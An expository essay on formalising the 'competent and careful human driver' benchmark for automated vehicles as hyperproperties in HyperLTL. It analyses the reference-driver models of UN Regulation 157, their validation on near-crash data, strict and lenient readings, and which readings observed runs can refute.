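# Comparative driving requirements as hyperproperties, and how far they can be proved

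## The requirement, and what a hyperproperty is

Comparative driving requirements are safety rules under which self-driving vehicles are judged against a human driver instead of a set speed or following distance. The vehicle must avoid every collision that a competent and careful driver would have avoided in the same situation. Collisions that such a driver could not have avoided do not count against it.

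On 24 June 2026 the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems, which require a system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). No vehicle could obey a simpler rule that banned all collisions. Even a perfectly functioning automated vehicle cannot avoid every collision, according to *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020). For example, another car may swerve across its path too close for any brakes to stop it in time. Comparison with a human driver is a way to separate such crashes from those that better driving would have prevented.

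When a slower car cuts into a short gap ahead of an automated vehicle on a motorway, the vehicle may brake and still hit it. The vehicle's recorder keeps the whole event, including the gap, both speeds, and when and how hard the vehicle braked. But an investigator can't determine from the recording whether a competent driver would also have hit the car, because that depends on a second run, in which the same car cuts in at the same moment but a competent driver is in charge. That run never happened, so someone has to construct it. The reference driver serves this purpose. It is a model of a competent and careful human driver from which one can work out what that driver would have done.

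### Judging traces one at a time, or together

A scenario is the starting situation plus everything the other road users and the road do. A trace is the record over time of one run of a system in one scenario. The theory of traces needed for the comparison comes from computer security. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) treat a trace as a sequence of states, each holding whatever the modeller chooses to record, and a system as the set of all traces it can produce. If a run ends, they repeat its last state forever, so that every trace is infinite and one definition covers them all.

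On their definition, a trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it when all its traces belong to that set. An inspector can therefore check the traces one at a time, without referring back to earlier ones. "No collision" is an example. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. Each member represents a whole system, and a system satisfies the hyperproperty when its complete set of traces is one of those members. They also coined the word, which Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *AutoHyper*, date to 2008.

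An example shows why the extra layer of sets is needed. Suppose that in a single cut-in, the automated vehicle and the reference driver each have one possible run. The vehicle's trace is either V-clear (a car cuts in, the vehicle brakes, a gap remains) or V-crash (a car cuts in, the vehicle brakes, the cars touch). The driver's trace is likewise D-clear or D-crash. Pooling the two traces in one set gives four possible sets.

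| Set of traces | No collision on any trace | Vehicle avoids the collision if the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| V-clear, D-clear | holds | holds |
| V-clear, D-crash | fails | holds |
| V-crash, D-crash | fails | holds |
| V-crash, D-clear | fails | fails |

No trace property can reproduce the right-hand column. It would have to accept the set with two clear runs, so V-clear and D-clear would both be acceptable traces. It would also have to accept the set with two crashes, so V-crash and D-crash would be acceptable too. All four traces would then be acceptable, and the property would accept the pair V-crash and D-clear, which the rule is meant to exclude. V-crash is the same trace in both sets that contain it, but whether it is tolerable depends on the other trace in the set. As a hyperproperty, the requirement is the collection of the sets in the table's top three rows.

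A hyperproperty applies to one system, but the vehicle and the driver are two. One remedy is to pool their traces under labels, as in the table. Clarkson and Schneider mention another, the product system, which runs two systems side by side as one, so that each state is a pair of states. A single trace of the product records both the vehicle's crash and the driver's escape, so a relation between two traces becomes a property of one. Clarkson and Schneider prove that a product of a system with itself achieves this whenever some fixed number of finite traces is always enough to demonstrate a violation. Two traces are enough for the cut-in as long as the scenario has an end, because before then the driver might still crash.

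Many requirements outside road traffic are of the same kind. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a service contract. "In each run the mean response time is below one second" is a trace property, but "the mean response time over all runs is below one second" is not, because a slow run is acceptable if enough of the others are fast. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a robot that must cross a grid from a start cell to a goal cell in the fewest steps while avoiding forbidden cells. One trace is enough to check whether the robot reached the goal and avoided the forbidden cells, but checking whether its route was the shortest requires comparing it with other routes.

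### Writing the comparison down in HyperLTL

A proof needs a more exact language than English, such as linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes how a single trace unfolds. Driving requirements mostly use two of its operators, G ("always") and F ("eventually"), which many papers write as □ and ◇. The formula G ¬collision, where ¬ is "not", means that no collision occurs at any moment of the trace. F goal means that the robot is at its goal at some moment.

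LTL has no means of mentioning a second trace. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, removed that limit with HyperLTL, an extension whose name Schneider had suggested, according to the acknowledgements of *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013). A HyperLTL formula opens with quantifiers, which pick out traces and name them. ∀π reads "for all traces π", and ∃π reads "there is a trace π". After the quantifiers comes an ordinary LTL formula, except that every fact carries the name of its trace, so that collision(π) means a collision on π. For a reference driver with exactly one run in each scenario, the comparative requirement comes out as:

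∀π. ∀π′. ( vehicle(π) ∧ driver(π′) ∧ G same-surroundings(π, π′) ) → ( G ¬collision(π′) → G ¬collision(π) )

The formula means the following for any two traces π and π′. If π is a run of the vehicle, π′ is a run of the reference driver, and the other road users and the road do the same on both at every moment, then π never has a collision if π′ never has one. The sign ∧ means "and", the arrow means "if, then", and same-surroundings abbreviates a list of facts that must agree on the two traces. The pair V-crash and D-clear violates the formula, because V-crash has a collision and D-clear never does.

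The robot's shortest route needs a different opening. If a robot that reaches the goal stays there, one can write

∃π. ∀π′. F goal(π) ∧ G ( goal(π′) → goal(π) )

which means that some trace π reaches the goal, and that whenever any other trace is at the goal, π is there already. *Bounded Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2020) puts the idea in similar words: the shortest path reaches the goal before all others. Wang, Nalluri and Pajic (2019), in *Hyperproperties for Robotics*, use the same order of quantifiers for robustness, where a planned path must reach the goal and so must every path that results from disturbing it.

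The order and kind of the quantifiers affect what a requirement means and whether observed traces can refute it. Take a drinks machine, and let each possible purchase be a trace. "The same button always gives the same drink" is a forall-forall requirement: for all purchases π and π′, if the buttons match, the drinks match. Two receipts can refute it, one for tea and one for soup from the same button. "Whatever you can buy with a card you can also buy with coins" is a forall-exists requirement, because it says that for every card purchase there is a coin purchase of the same drink, which may be a different one for each card purchase. No set of receipts can refute this, since the lack of a coin receipt for tea could mean that the machine doesn't accept coins for tea or just that nobody has tried. To find out, one has to know everything the machine can do.

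Taping over the coin slot leaves the machine with fewer possible runs. The claim about buttons is still true, since removing purchases cannot create two that conflict, but the claim about coins is now false. This illustrates a general warning in Clarkson and Schneider. Removing possible runs from a system never breaks a trace property, which engineers rely on when they refine a rough design into a precise one, but it can break a hyperproperty. Their example is a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, with nothing to determine which. Its possible outputs do not depend on the secret, but they would if the program were narrowed to always output the secret bit. Likewise, a proof of a forall-exists driving requirement that uses a loosely specified reference driver may fail once somebody narrows that driver's possible behaviour.

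Both patterns have long been used in security. Clarkson and colleagues write observational determinism, which requires a program to look deterministic to users without clearance, as forall-forall. They write noninference as forall-exists, since for every run there must be another that looks the same to those users but has all the secret inputs blanked out.

### What a proof delivers

All this assumes that someone can say what a competent driver does. Sogokon and colleagues judged similar requirements, aviation rules that refer to an operator with a certain level of skill, "not presently amenable to formalisation". They are surely right about the phrase itself, since no logic contains a symbol for competence. But a rule can replace the phrase with a definite model, as UN Regulation 157 does with its formulas for a reference driver. The comparison with that model can then be formal, though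 a proof about the model cannot establish whether it fairly represents a competent driver.

Given models of the vehicle, the driver and the traffic, there are two main routes to a proof. One is model checking, which automatically and exhaustively checks a model's behaviour against a formal requirement. If the model has finitely many states, the result covers every trace, including the infinitely long ones, and if the requirement fails, the check usually produces traces that show the violation. Clarkson and colleagues proved that checking such a model against a HyperLTL requirement is decidable, meaning that an algorithm exists that always stops with the right answer. They described their own algorithm as impractical for real-world programs.

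Deductive proof derives a requirement from a model by the rules of a logic, usually with a proof assistant, a program that checks each step. The model may have infinitely many states. Much of the work is finding an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step of the system preserves. A typical candidate is "the gap is at least as long as the distance needed to stop", and if it always holds, so does "no collision". Sogokon and colleagues consider the assurance from such proofs unrivalled, but acknowledge that they require a good deal of human expertise. A failed attempt is also less informative than in model checking, because the requirement may be false or people may just not have found the right invariant.

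Testing runs the actual vehicle or a simulation of it, so it can expose faults that the modeller never thought of, but it covers only the runs carried out. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) illustrates the difference between testing and formal verification at a road junction. The study derived a condition under which the vehicle should be safe, then simulated each situation eight times, varying the other car's behaviour. Where the condition held, no simulation ended in a collision. Where it did not hold, some situations led to a crash in fewer of the eight runs than others. These are harder to find by testing, because the tester has to try the rare behaviour of the other car that causes the crash. The formal argument covered all the modelled behaviours by using two extreme ones.

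The new UN rules require manufacturers to provide evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world trials, according to UN News (2026). Road trials are suited to comparing averages, which differs from the comparison in the cut-in. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* quotes an older estimate by Smith that an automated vehicle would have to drive 725,000 miles without a crash to show with 99% confidence that it crashes less often than a human driver, or 300 million miles for fatal crashes alone. The calculation assumes that crashes occur at random at a steady rate. If humans crash once in every m miles, the chance of driving n miles without a crash at that rate is e^(−n/m), which falls to 1% when n is about 4.6 times m. The first figure therefore corresponds to one human crash in roughly 157,000 miles. But a fleet could pass this test and still hit cars that a competent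 driver would have avoided, if it made up for those crashes elsewhere, just as quick runs offset slow ones in the service contract. The comparative requirement doesn't allow this, because it applies to each scenario separately.

Proving it for real vehicles is harder than the example with four traces suggests, for three reasons. First, competent drivers do not all react equally fast, so a realistic reference driver has several possible runs in one scenario. Somebody must decide whether the automated vehicle has to match the best of them or only the worst, and that choice changes the quantifiers. Second, cars move continuously, while the model-checking result covers systems with finitely many states. Anand, Murali and colleagues (2021) note in *Verification of Hyperproperties for Uncertain Dynamical Systems via Barrier Certificates* that the HyperLTL question is undecidable in general for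 continuous state spaces, because even for simple continuous systems, no algorithm can always decide whether the system will ever reach a given set of states. Third, traffic can contain any number of vehicles, so the space of scenarios is unbounded, and an exhaustive check with three vehicles does not show what happens with four.

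## UN Regulation 157: a reference driver given by formulas

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake a vehicle within its lane. They may operate only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and the two directions of traffic are physically separated. The current series of amendments, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), took effect on 4 January 2023 and raised the systems' top speed from 60 to 130 km/h. The later supplements listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) cover other matters, such as data recording and lane changes by heavy vehicles.

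### What the rule requires

Part of the regulation involves no comparison with a driver. Under paragraph 5.2.4 the vehicle must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane. Under paragraphs 5.2.5.1 to 5.2.5.3 it must also avoid three kinds of collision outright:

- with a leading car that brakes as hard as it can, unless that car has just cut in too close;
- with a pedestrian who walks across its path in plain view at up to 5 km/h, as long as the vehicle is doing no more than 60 km/h;
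- with a slower car that cuts in with enough time to spare.

In a cut-in, the time to collision is the gap divided by the speed difference v. It is long enough if it exceeds v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, and the car's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. If the automated vehicle is doing 60 km/h and the other car 30 km/h, the threshold is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres. All of these are trace properties, which an inspector can check on a single recording.

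Paragraph 5.2.7 contains the comparison. In conditions that those paragraphs do not specify, the vehicle must perform at least at "the level at which a competent and careful human driver could minimize the risks". Annex 3 contains two models of such a driver, which "may be taken as guidance". The original wording, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), was a little firmer, requiring manufacturers to demonstrate compliance "by taking guidance" from the corresponding appendix.

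"Could" refers to what the driver is able to do, which matters once a driver has several possible runs. "Minimize the risks" covers more than avoiding a collision, because a slower impact is a smaller risk. Annex 3 reduces this to a yes-or-no question by calling a scenario preventable if the simulated driver avoids the collision and unpreventable if not.

Other parts of the regulation set different standards. Paragraph 5.1.1 requires the vehicle to avoid any collision that "can be safely avoided without causing another one", and does not mention a driver. Taken literally, this demands more than paragraph 5.2.7, because Annex 3 expects automated vehicles to avoid some collisions that a human could not. Paragraph 5.1.1 also bans "unreasonable risks", which Annex 4 defines as an overall level of risk higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. An overall level is an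 average, so good results in some scenarios can offset crashes in others. Only the preventable-or-unpreventable test of Annex 3 compares the automated vehicle with a human driver scenario by scenario.

### The reaction-time model

Annex 3 applies to three types of scenario. In a cut-in, another vehicle suddenly merges in front of the automated vehicle. In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the lane, which may reveal a stationary vehicle. In a deceleration scenario, the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes.

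The reaction-time model, which the regulation calls "Performance model 1", represents a driver who brakes hard after a fixed delay. In a cut-in it works as follows:

1. The other car may wander up to 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane without any response. Once its centre is further out than that, the clock starts.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, and another 0.75 seconds pass before the car starts to slow down.
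3. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The figure is 0.85 g once the other car is fully in front.

For a cut-out, the model keeps the 0.375-metre boundary and the 0.4 seconds, but the danger threshold is a headway (the gap divided by the driver's own speed) of 2 seconds. In a deceleration scenario, the 0.4 seconds start when the car ahead brakes harder than 5 m/s². According to Annex 3, a driver with a 2-second headway can cope with a car ahead braking at up to 1 g.

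From these figures one can work out how much room the driver needs. Suppose the other car leaves its wandering zone and carries on into the lane at constant speed. During the 1.15 seconds of delay the gap shrinks by 1.15v, and the gradual build-up of braking costs about as much as another 0.3 seconds of delay. At 0.774 g, the driver therefore matches the other car's speed in time if the gap at the start was at least

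1.45v + v²/15.2 − 0.1 metres,

with v in metres per second. For speed differences of 20, 30 and 40 km/h this gives 10.0, 16.5 and 24.1 metres. With a smaller gap the driver hits the car, provided that it has moved far enough across by then to be in the way.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, describe the reference driver as waiting until the time to collision drops below 2 seconds, however early the cut-in began. But above a speed difference of a little over 100 km/h, 2 seconds is too little time to brake, even at 0.85 g. If a car pulls out at 25 km/h in front of this driver doing 130 km/h, the two collide whether the gap was 60 metres or 600. The outright rule in paragraph 5.2.5.2 covers many of these cases, since it requires the automated vehicle to avoid the car in this example whenever the time to collision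 at the lane marking exceeds about 2.8 seconds. The data sheets in Annex 3, which plot simulated results for this model, stop at 60 km/h.

### The Fuzzy Safety Model

"Performance model 2", known as the Fuzzy Safety Model, represents a driver who anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to it. "Fuzzy" means that danger is a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or a no. The model first makes a lateral check, which finds a risk in a cut-in if the other car is ahead, slower and moving towards the driver's lane, and if

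sideways gap / sideways speed < (gap ahead + both car lengths) / v + 0.1 s.

The left side is the time the other car needs to close the sideways gap, and the right side is roughly the time the driver needs to get completely past that car. If the other car would close the gap first, the paths conflict.

A longitudinal check then produces two danger scores, both of which allow for a reaction time of 0.75 seconds. The proactive score assumes that the other car brakes to a stop at 7 m/s². It is 0 if the driver could stop more than 4 metres behind that car by braking at a comfortable 4 m/s², and it rises to 1 as the gap shrinks to the point where braking at the maximum of 6 m/s² would leave only 2 metres. The critical score assumes that the other car keeps its speed, and it rises from 0 to 1 as the braking needed to match that speed increases from 4 m/s² to 6 m/s².

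If only the proactive score is above 0, the driver brakes at that score times 4 m/s². If the critical score is above 0, the driver brakes at between 4 and 6 m/s². Braking begins after the 0.75-second reaction time and builds up at 12.65 m/s³, almost exactly the rate in the reaction-time model. In the other two scenario types, the obstacle is already in the driver's lane, so there is no lateral check. In a cut-out, the reaction time cannot start until the departing car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of the lane.

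With the driver at a steady 60 km/h and the other car at 30 km/h, the formulas give the following braking, before any delay.

| Gap when the other car starts to cut in | Fuzzy Safety Model | Reaction-time model |
|---|---|---|
| more than 46.3 m | none | none |
| 46.3 m down to 32.7 m | rises from 0 to 4 m/s² | none |
| 32.7 m down to 14.9 m | 4 m/s² | none until 16.7 m, then 7.6 m/s² |
| 14.9 m down to 12.0 m | rises from 4 to 6 m/s² | 7.6 m/s² |
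| less than 12.0 m | 6 m/s² | 7.6 m/s² |

The Fuzzy Safety Model's driver brakes early and gently, and the lateral check does little to prevent that braking. Suppose two cars are each 4.5 metres long, with 1.7 metres between their sides. At a gap of 46 metres, the driver needs 6.6 seconds to get past, so a sideways drift of about 25 centimetres per second is enough to count as a conflict, even though cars drift like that without changing lanes.

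### Preventable as a region

Each model produces exactly one run in each scenario, once the details that Annex 3 leaves open are settled. Olleja and colleagues note, for example, that it does not describe how to calculate the time to collision. Five numbers describe a cut-in, each within a limited range: the two starting speeds, the gap along the road, the sideways gap and the other car's sideways speed. A cut-in scenario is therefore a point in a five-dimensional space, and the preventable scenarios form a region of that space.

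Let P be the region in which the reference driver avoids the collision, and A the region in which the automated vehicle does. The comparative requirement is that P lies inside A. The recording of the vehicle's run contains the starting speeds and gaps, so the inspector can calculate from them what the reference driver would have done, without observing a second trace. Fixing the driver in this way turns the hyperproperty into a trace property that includes a fairly long calculation.

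For a simple enough vehicle, the proof takes one line of algebra. A vehicle that starts braking 0.5 seconds after the other car leaves its wandering zone, and immediately brakes at 6 m/s², needs a gap of 0.5v + v²/12 metres. The reaction-time driver needs 1.45v + v²/15.2 − 0.1 metres, which is more at every speed difference from 2.3 m/s, where the driver's formula starts to apply, to 36 m/s (130 km/h). So wherever the driver can brake in time, the vehicle can too. The algebra leaves out the case in which the gap is so short that the driver avoids the collision by getting past the other car before it arrives.

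Real vehicles do not come with a formula for A. A proof would need a formal model of the automated vehicle, including how late its sensors may notice a cut-in and how its software responds, but the regulation doesn't require such a model. Under Annex 4, the manufacturer submits documents that explain the system and its safety concept, and the approval authority uses "targeted spot checks and tests" to verify that the safety argument is strong enough.

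The formulas cover only the three types of scenario, although paragraph 5.2.7 applies to others as well. A tyre in the road or two cars merging from both sides at once would need a different model, and there is no limit to the number of such combinations in motorway traffic. Even within the three types, both modelled drivers can only brake, so a collision that a human would avoid by steering counts as unpreventable if braking alone cannot prevent it.

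The regulation also contains no rule for choosing between the two models, so if one driver avoids a collision and the other does not, it is unclear under Annex 3 whether the scenario is preventable. Anyone writing a proof has to state which model they used, and a manufacturer would naturally prefer the one that is easier to satisfy.

### Testing the models on real near-crashes

We could draw conclusions about human drivers from a proof that P lies inside A only if P is roughly the region in which competent humans avoid collisions. Olleja and colleagues tested this on near-crashes, events in which a driver escaped a collision by a sudden manoeuvre. Their data came from SHRP2, a study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving on American public roads over two years. They started with 685 cut-in events, three of which were crashes. An earlier project had reviewed 209 of the near-crashes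 and kept 51. It excluded, among others, those in which the driver steered instead of braking or distraction had played a part. After further exclusions, mostly for poor video, 38 remained.

For each event, they reconstructed the other car's path from the video by hand. They removed the human driver's response by holding that driver's speed constant from the moment deceleration first reached 0.2 m/s², and let each of the two models take over the braking. The other car always followed its original path. As a baseline, they also ran all 38 events with no braking, and 24 ended in a crash.

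| | Reaction-time model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Share of those events in which it braked later (or earlier) than the human | 79% later | 74% earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

In all three of the reaction-time model's crashes, the other car moved sideways relatively fast. Olleja and colleagues attribute the crashes to the model's trigger, which depends on the other car's position but not its sideways speed, and to the delay that follows, which is fixed however urgent the situation is. For example, a car that moves sideways at 1.5 m/s covers 1.7 metres, about half a lane, in the 1.15 seconds before the model begins to brake. The human drivers reacted sooner. They braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane in 63% of the events,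 compared with 35% for the model.

The Fuzzy Safety Model did not crash in any of the events, but in five of them it braked more than 2 seconds before the human did, and once it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues also cite an earlier test by Mattas and colleagues on ordinary motorway traffic, in which the model often responded to cars that never crossed the lane marking. The model may already have slowed down when a real cut-in begins, and so avoid a collision that no human would have anticipated. Requiring automated vehicles to match the model would be stricter than paragraph 5.2.7.

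Three crashes in 24 dangerous events are too few to give a reliable crash rate. The sample also favours the humans, since it consists of events in which they avoided a crash. Olleja and colleagues think this matters little, because crashes were so rare among the 685 events. They also doubt that the drivers were better than average. Two thirds were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed drivers in the United States, and the search for events relied on signs such as harsh braking, so it tended to miss people who slow down in good time. If they are right, a competent and careful driver should have reacted even earlier than these drivers did, which makes the reaction-time model look worse.

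I would give the three cases more weight than the percentages. A claim that no competent driver could avoid a collision is false if even one competent driver avoided it, and here three people, probably of ordinary skill, avoided collisions that the reaction-time model classifies as unpreventable.

An automated vehicle could match the reaction-time model in every scenario, with a flawless proof, and still crash in all three.

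### The rules of 2026

The UN rules adopted in June 2026, Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, keep the human benchmark but change how manufacturers show they have met it. They cover automated driving in general, not just lane keeping, and follow "a safety-case approach" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on sale. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary on the January draft by the law firm Sidley, contrasts this approach with prescribing a single performance metric.

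The Japanese co-chair of the working group that drafted the rules drew the same contrast in March 2026. He said the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

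A proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, partly explains why. It describes the competent and careful driver as a general concept and a "technology-neutral comparator". Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the concept, with allowance for national differences. They could use a reference driver, an approach based on behaviour, or several approaches together, with no presumption that any of them is better than the others. The breadth of the rules is probably another reason. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), and one set of reaction times and braking rates would be unlikely to suit them all. The car industry's representative also welcomed the result because it bridges countries with different certification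 systems.

In *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*, S&P Global expected the rules to be in force within a month. That was too early for Regulation 185, which was still described as a draft in a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July. Once the adoption procedure is complete, the regulation takes effect on the date given in its text, except in countries that have given notice that they disagree with it or do not intend to apply it on that date. Countries use the Global Technical Regulation as a framework for writing their own rules, so its practical effect depends on those rules.

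Under the proposed guidance, a manufacturer could presumably still include a proof against the Annex 3 formulas in its safety case. It would then have to defend its choice of reference driver as well as the proof, and the three crashes in the near-crash study would be an obvious objection to the reaction-time model.

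## A cut-in with a driver whose reaction time varies

Both modelled drivers in UN Regulation 157 have fixed reaction times, so each either always avoids a given collision or never does. A real driver's reaction time varies from one occasion to the next. The following cut-in shows what happens to the comparative requirement when the reference driver's reaction time varies too. The example is illustrative, and its round numbers don't come from any regulation.

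A car cuts in ahead, travelling 6 m/s more slowly than the vehicle behind it, and keeps its speed. The vehicle behind continues at the same speed for d seconds, then brakes at 7.5 m/s². The gap shrinks by 6d metres during the delay and by another 6²/(2 × 7.5) = 2.4 metres during the 0.8 seconds of braking needed to match speeds. The starting gap must therefore be at least 6d + 2.4 metres to avoid a collision.

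Suppose the reference driver's delay can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, while the automated vehicle always takes 1.0 second. The driver model is nondeterministic, meaning it allows every delay in that range but assigns no probabilities.

| | Delay | Gap needed | Outcome at a gap of 7 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickest reference run | 0.5 s | 5.4 m | stays clear by 1.6 m |
| Automated vehicle | 1.0 s | 8.4 m | hits the car, 4.6 m/s faster than it |
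| Slowest reference run | 1.5 s | 11.4 m | hits the car, 6 m/s faster than it, before braking |

In a cut-in at 7 metres, the reference driver avoids the collision only by reacting within about 0.77 seconds, so we can't say whether "a competent driver would have avoided the collision" until we decide which runs count.

### The strict and the lenient reading

On the strict reading, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if at least one possible run of the reference driver avoids it. On the lenient reading, it must do so only if every possible run avoids it. With α for a trace of the vehicle and ρ for a trace of the reference driver, the strict reading is

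∀α. ∀ρ. ( same-scenario(α, ρ) ∧ F collision(α) ) → F collision(ρ)

and the lenient reading is

∀α. ∃ρ. same-scenario(α, ρ) ∧ ( F collision(α) → F collision(ρ) )

The strict formula means that if the vehicle collides, every reference run in the same scenario collides too. The lenient formula means that for each vehicle run there is a reference run in the same scenario that collides if the vehicle does. The same-scenario condition must stand before the arrow only in the strict formula. If it stood there in the lenient formula too, any reference run from another scenario would satisfy the formula, and the requirement would be empty.

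The vehicle with the 1.0-second delay fails the strict reading because, at a gap of 7 metres, it collides and the quickest reference run does not. That one pair of traces is enough to prove the failure. Proving that the vehicle meets the lenient reading requires checking every gap. The vehicle collides only when the gap is below 8.4 metres, and at every such gap the slowest reference run collides too. At all other gaps the vehicle does not collide, so any reference run can serve as ρ.

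A vehicle with a delay of 1.6 seconds needs 12.0 metres to avoid a collision and fails both readings. It fails the lenient reading only in a narrow band of scenarios. At 7 metres the slowest reference run also collides, so the lenient reading permits the vehicle's collision. At 11.7 metres the vehicle still hits the car, but none of the reference runs do.

If the driver has exactly one run in each scenario, "every run" and "some run" refer to the same trace, so the two readings are equivalent. Nobody using a single model from Annex 3 of Regulation 157 therefore has to choose between them.

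In the example, a longer delay never helps, so each reading amounts to comparing the vehicle with a single driver. The strict reading allows the vehicle a delay of at most 0.5 seconds, like the quickest driver, and the lenient reading allows 1.5 seconds, like the slowest. That equivalence no longer holds when drivers differ in more than one way. For example, Anna might react in 0.5 seconds but brake at only 4 m/s², while Ben reacts in 1.0 second and brakes at 7.5 m/s².

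| Closing speed | Gap Anna needs | Gap Ben needs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 7.5 m | 8.4 m |
| 20 m/s | 60 m | 46.7 m |

With Anna and Ben as the only reference drivers, the strict reading requires the vehicle to manage with 7.5 metres at the lower speed and 46.7 metres at the higher one, and neither driver can do both. The lenient reading accepts a vehicle that needs 8.4 and 60 metres, and so combines Ben's slow reactions with Anna's weak braking. A more natural requirement, between these two, is that the vehicle match the same driver at both speeds. The formulas above cannot express it because they allow a different ρ for each scenario. To express it, the model would have to record on each trace who is driving.

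### Loose driver models

Nobody knows the exact range of a competent driver's delays, so a modeller will get it slightly wrong. Widening the range to 0.4–2.0 seconds makes the strict reading harder to meet and the lenient one easier, so a proof of the strict reading for the wider range also holds for the true one. For a proof of the lenient reading to carry over, the modeller must instead make the range too narrow, which makes that reading harder to meet. For example, a range of 0.5–0.9 seconds turns the 1.0-second vehicle from a pass into a fail.

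*Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) proves the general theorem behind this. When a stand-in replaces a real set of traces, a proof about the stand-in also holds for the real set if the stand-in contains the whole set wherever the formula has "for all" and stays inside the set wherever it has "there is".

Both readings fail if the model is so loose that it allows every physically possible run. The strict reading then forbids every collision except those that begin in what Fraichard and Asama, quoted in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, called an inevitable collision state, from which the vehicle will hit something whatever it does, so the human driver no longer plays any part in the comparison. If the vehicle can avoid a collision only by braking, the exceptions are cut-ins with a gap below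 2.4 metres. The lenient reading requires nothing in the cut-in, because the possible runs include one in which the driver never brakes.

The opposite defect is a model with no run in some scenario. Annex 3, for example, has no driver model for a tyre in the road. The strict formula then holds vacuously, however badly the vehicle drives, because there is no ρ to compare. The lenient formula fails even if the vehicle steers round the tyre, because it requires a ρ. The lenient formula can be weakened by writing F collision(α) → ( same-scenario(α, ρ) ∧ F collision(ρ) ) after the quantifiers, so that only a vehicle that hits the tyre fails. But with either version of the lenient formula, meeting the strict reading no longer guarantees meeting the lenient one. That guarantee needs a separate proof that the driver model has at least one run in every scenario. Anyone who presents a proof of the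 strict reading ought to supply this one too, because otherwise a gap in the model can be mistaken for a success.

### What observed runs can refute

Suppose every scenario ends after a fixed time. In the example 2.3 seconds is enough, since by then even the slowest driver has either matched the other car's speed or hit it. If the vehicle crashes and one reference run does not, those two traces refute the strict reading, as they did in the cut-in with four traces. In the terms of *A Temporal Logic of Security*, the strict reading is then a 2-safety hyperproperty, which means that every violation contains a "bad thing" of at most two finite traces that no later event can put right.

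Recordings alone cannot refute the lenient reading. Even if a hundred competent drivers all avoid the car at 11.7 metres and the automated vehicle hits it, the next competent driver might react too slowly to avoid it.

Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019) show how general the problem is in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*. They consider requirements of the form "for every trace there is a trace such that F always holds between the two", where F compares the traces' current states. A requirement is monitorable if, whatever has been observed so far, further observations could still settle permanently whether it holds. They prove that a requirement of this form is not monitorable exactly when some state does not satisfy F with itself, but every state satisfies F with some conceivable state.

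The lenient reading has both features if we reduce each run to a single record of who drove, in which scenario, and with what result. A vehicle record never matches itself, because its match must come from the driver. Every vehicle record has a conceivable match, namely a driver who crashed in the same scenario. The requirement is therefore not monitorable, because no finite collection of test drives can determine whether it holds. It would hold if all conceivable runs turned out to be possible, and it would fail if one more vehicle crash turned up without a match. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion about HyperLTL, where hardly any formula that mixes "for all" with "there is" is monitorable.

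A monitor can overcome this problem if it has information about the system besides its recordings. Stucki and colleagues let the monitor use a model of what the system can do. Chalupa and colleagues distinguish observed traces from constructed ones, which a function called a generator computes while the monitor runs. They do not discuss driving, but one of their examples has the same structure. Several programs work on shared data at once, and their results must be ones that could also have come from the same operations done one after another. That sequential run never takes place, so the monitor constructs it, much as an investigator constructs the reference driver's run.

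They prove that a requirement of this kind, with "for all" over the observed traces and any quantifiers over constructed ones, is monitorable if some finite observation can refute it. (The only other case is a requirement that nothing could violate.) For the lenient reading, one recorded crash of the vehicle is such an observation, if one can prove from the driver model that no reference run collides. At 11.7 metres the proof takes one line, because the gap needed grows with the delay and the longest delay needs only 11.4 metres. Testing a thousand delays between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds would not prove this, because a colliding run might lie between two of them. Without such a shortcut, a computer must cover the whole range some other way, and this is also where model checkers have most of their trouble with "there is". For the strict reading a sample may be enough, since a single escape in the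 sample refutes it.

No number of recordings can prove either reading, because the next vehicle run may be worse than all the earlier ones.

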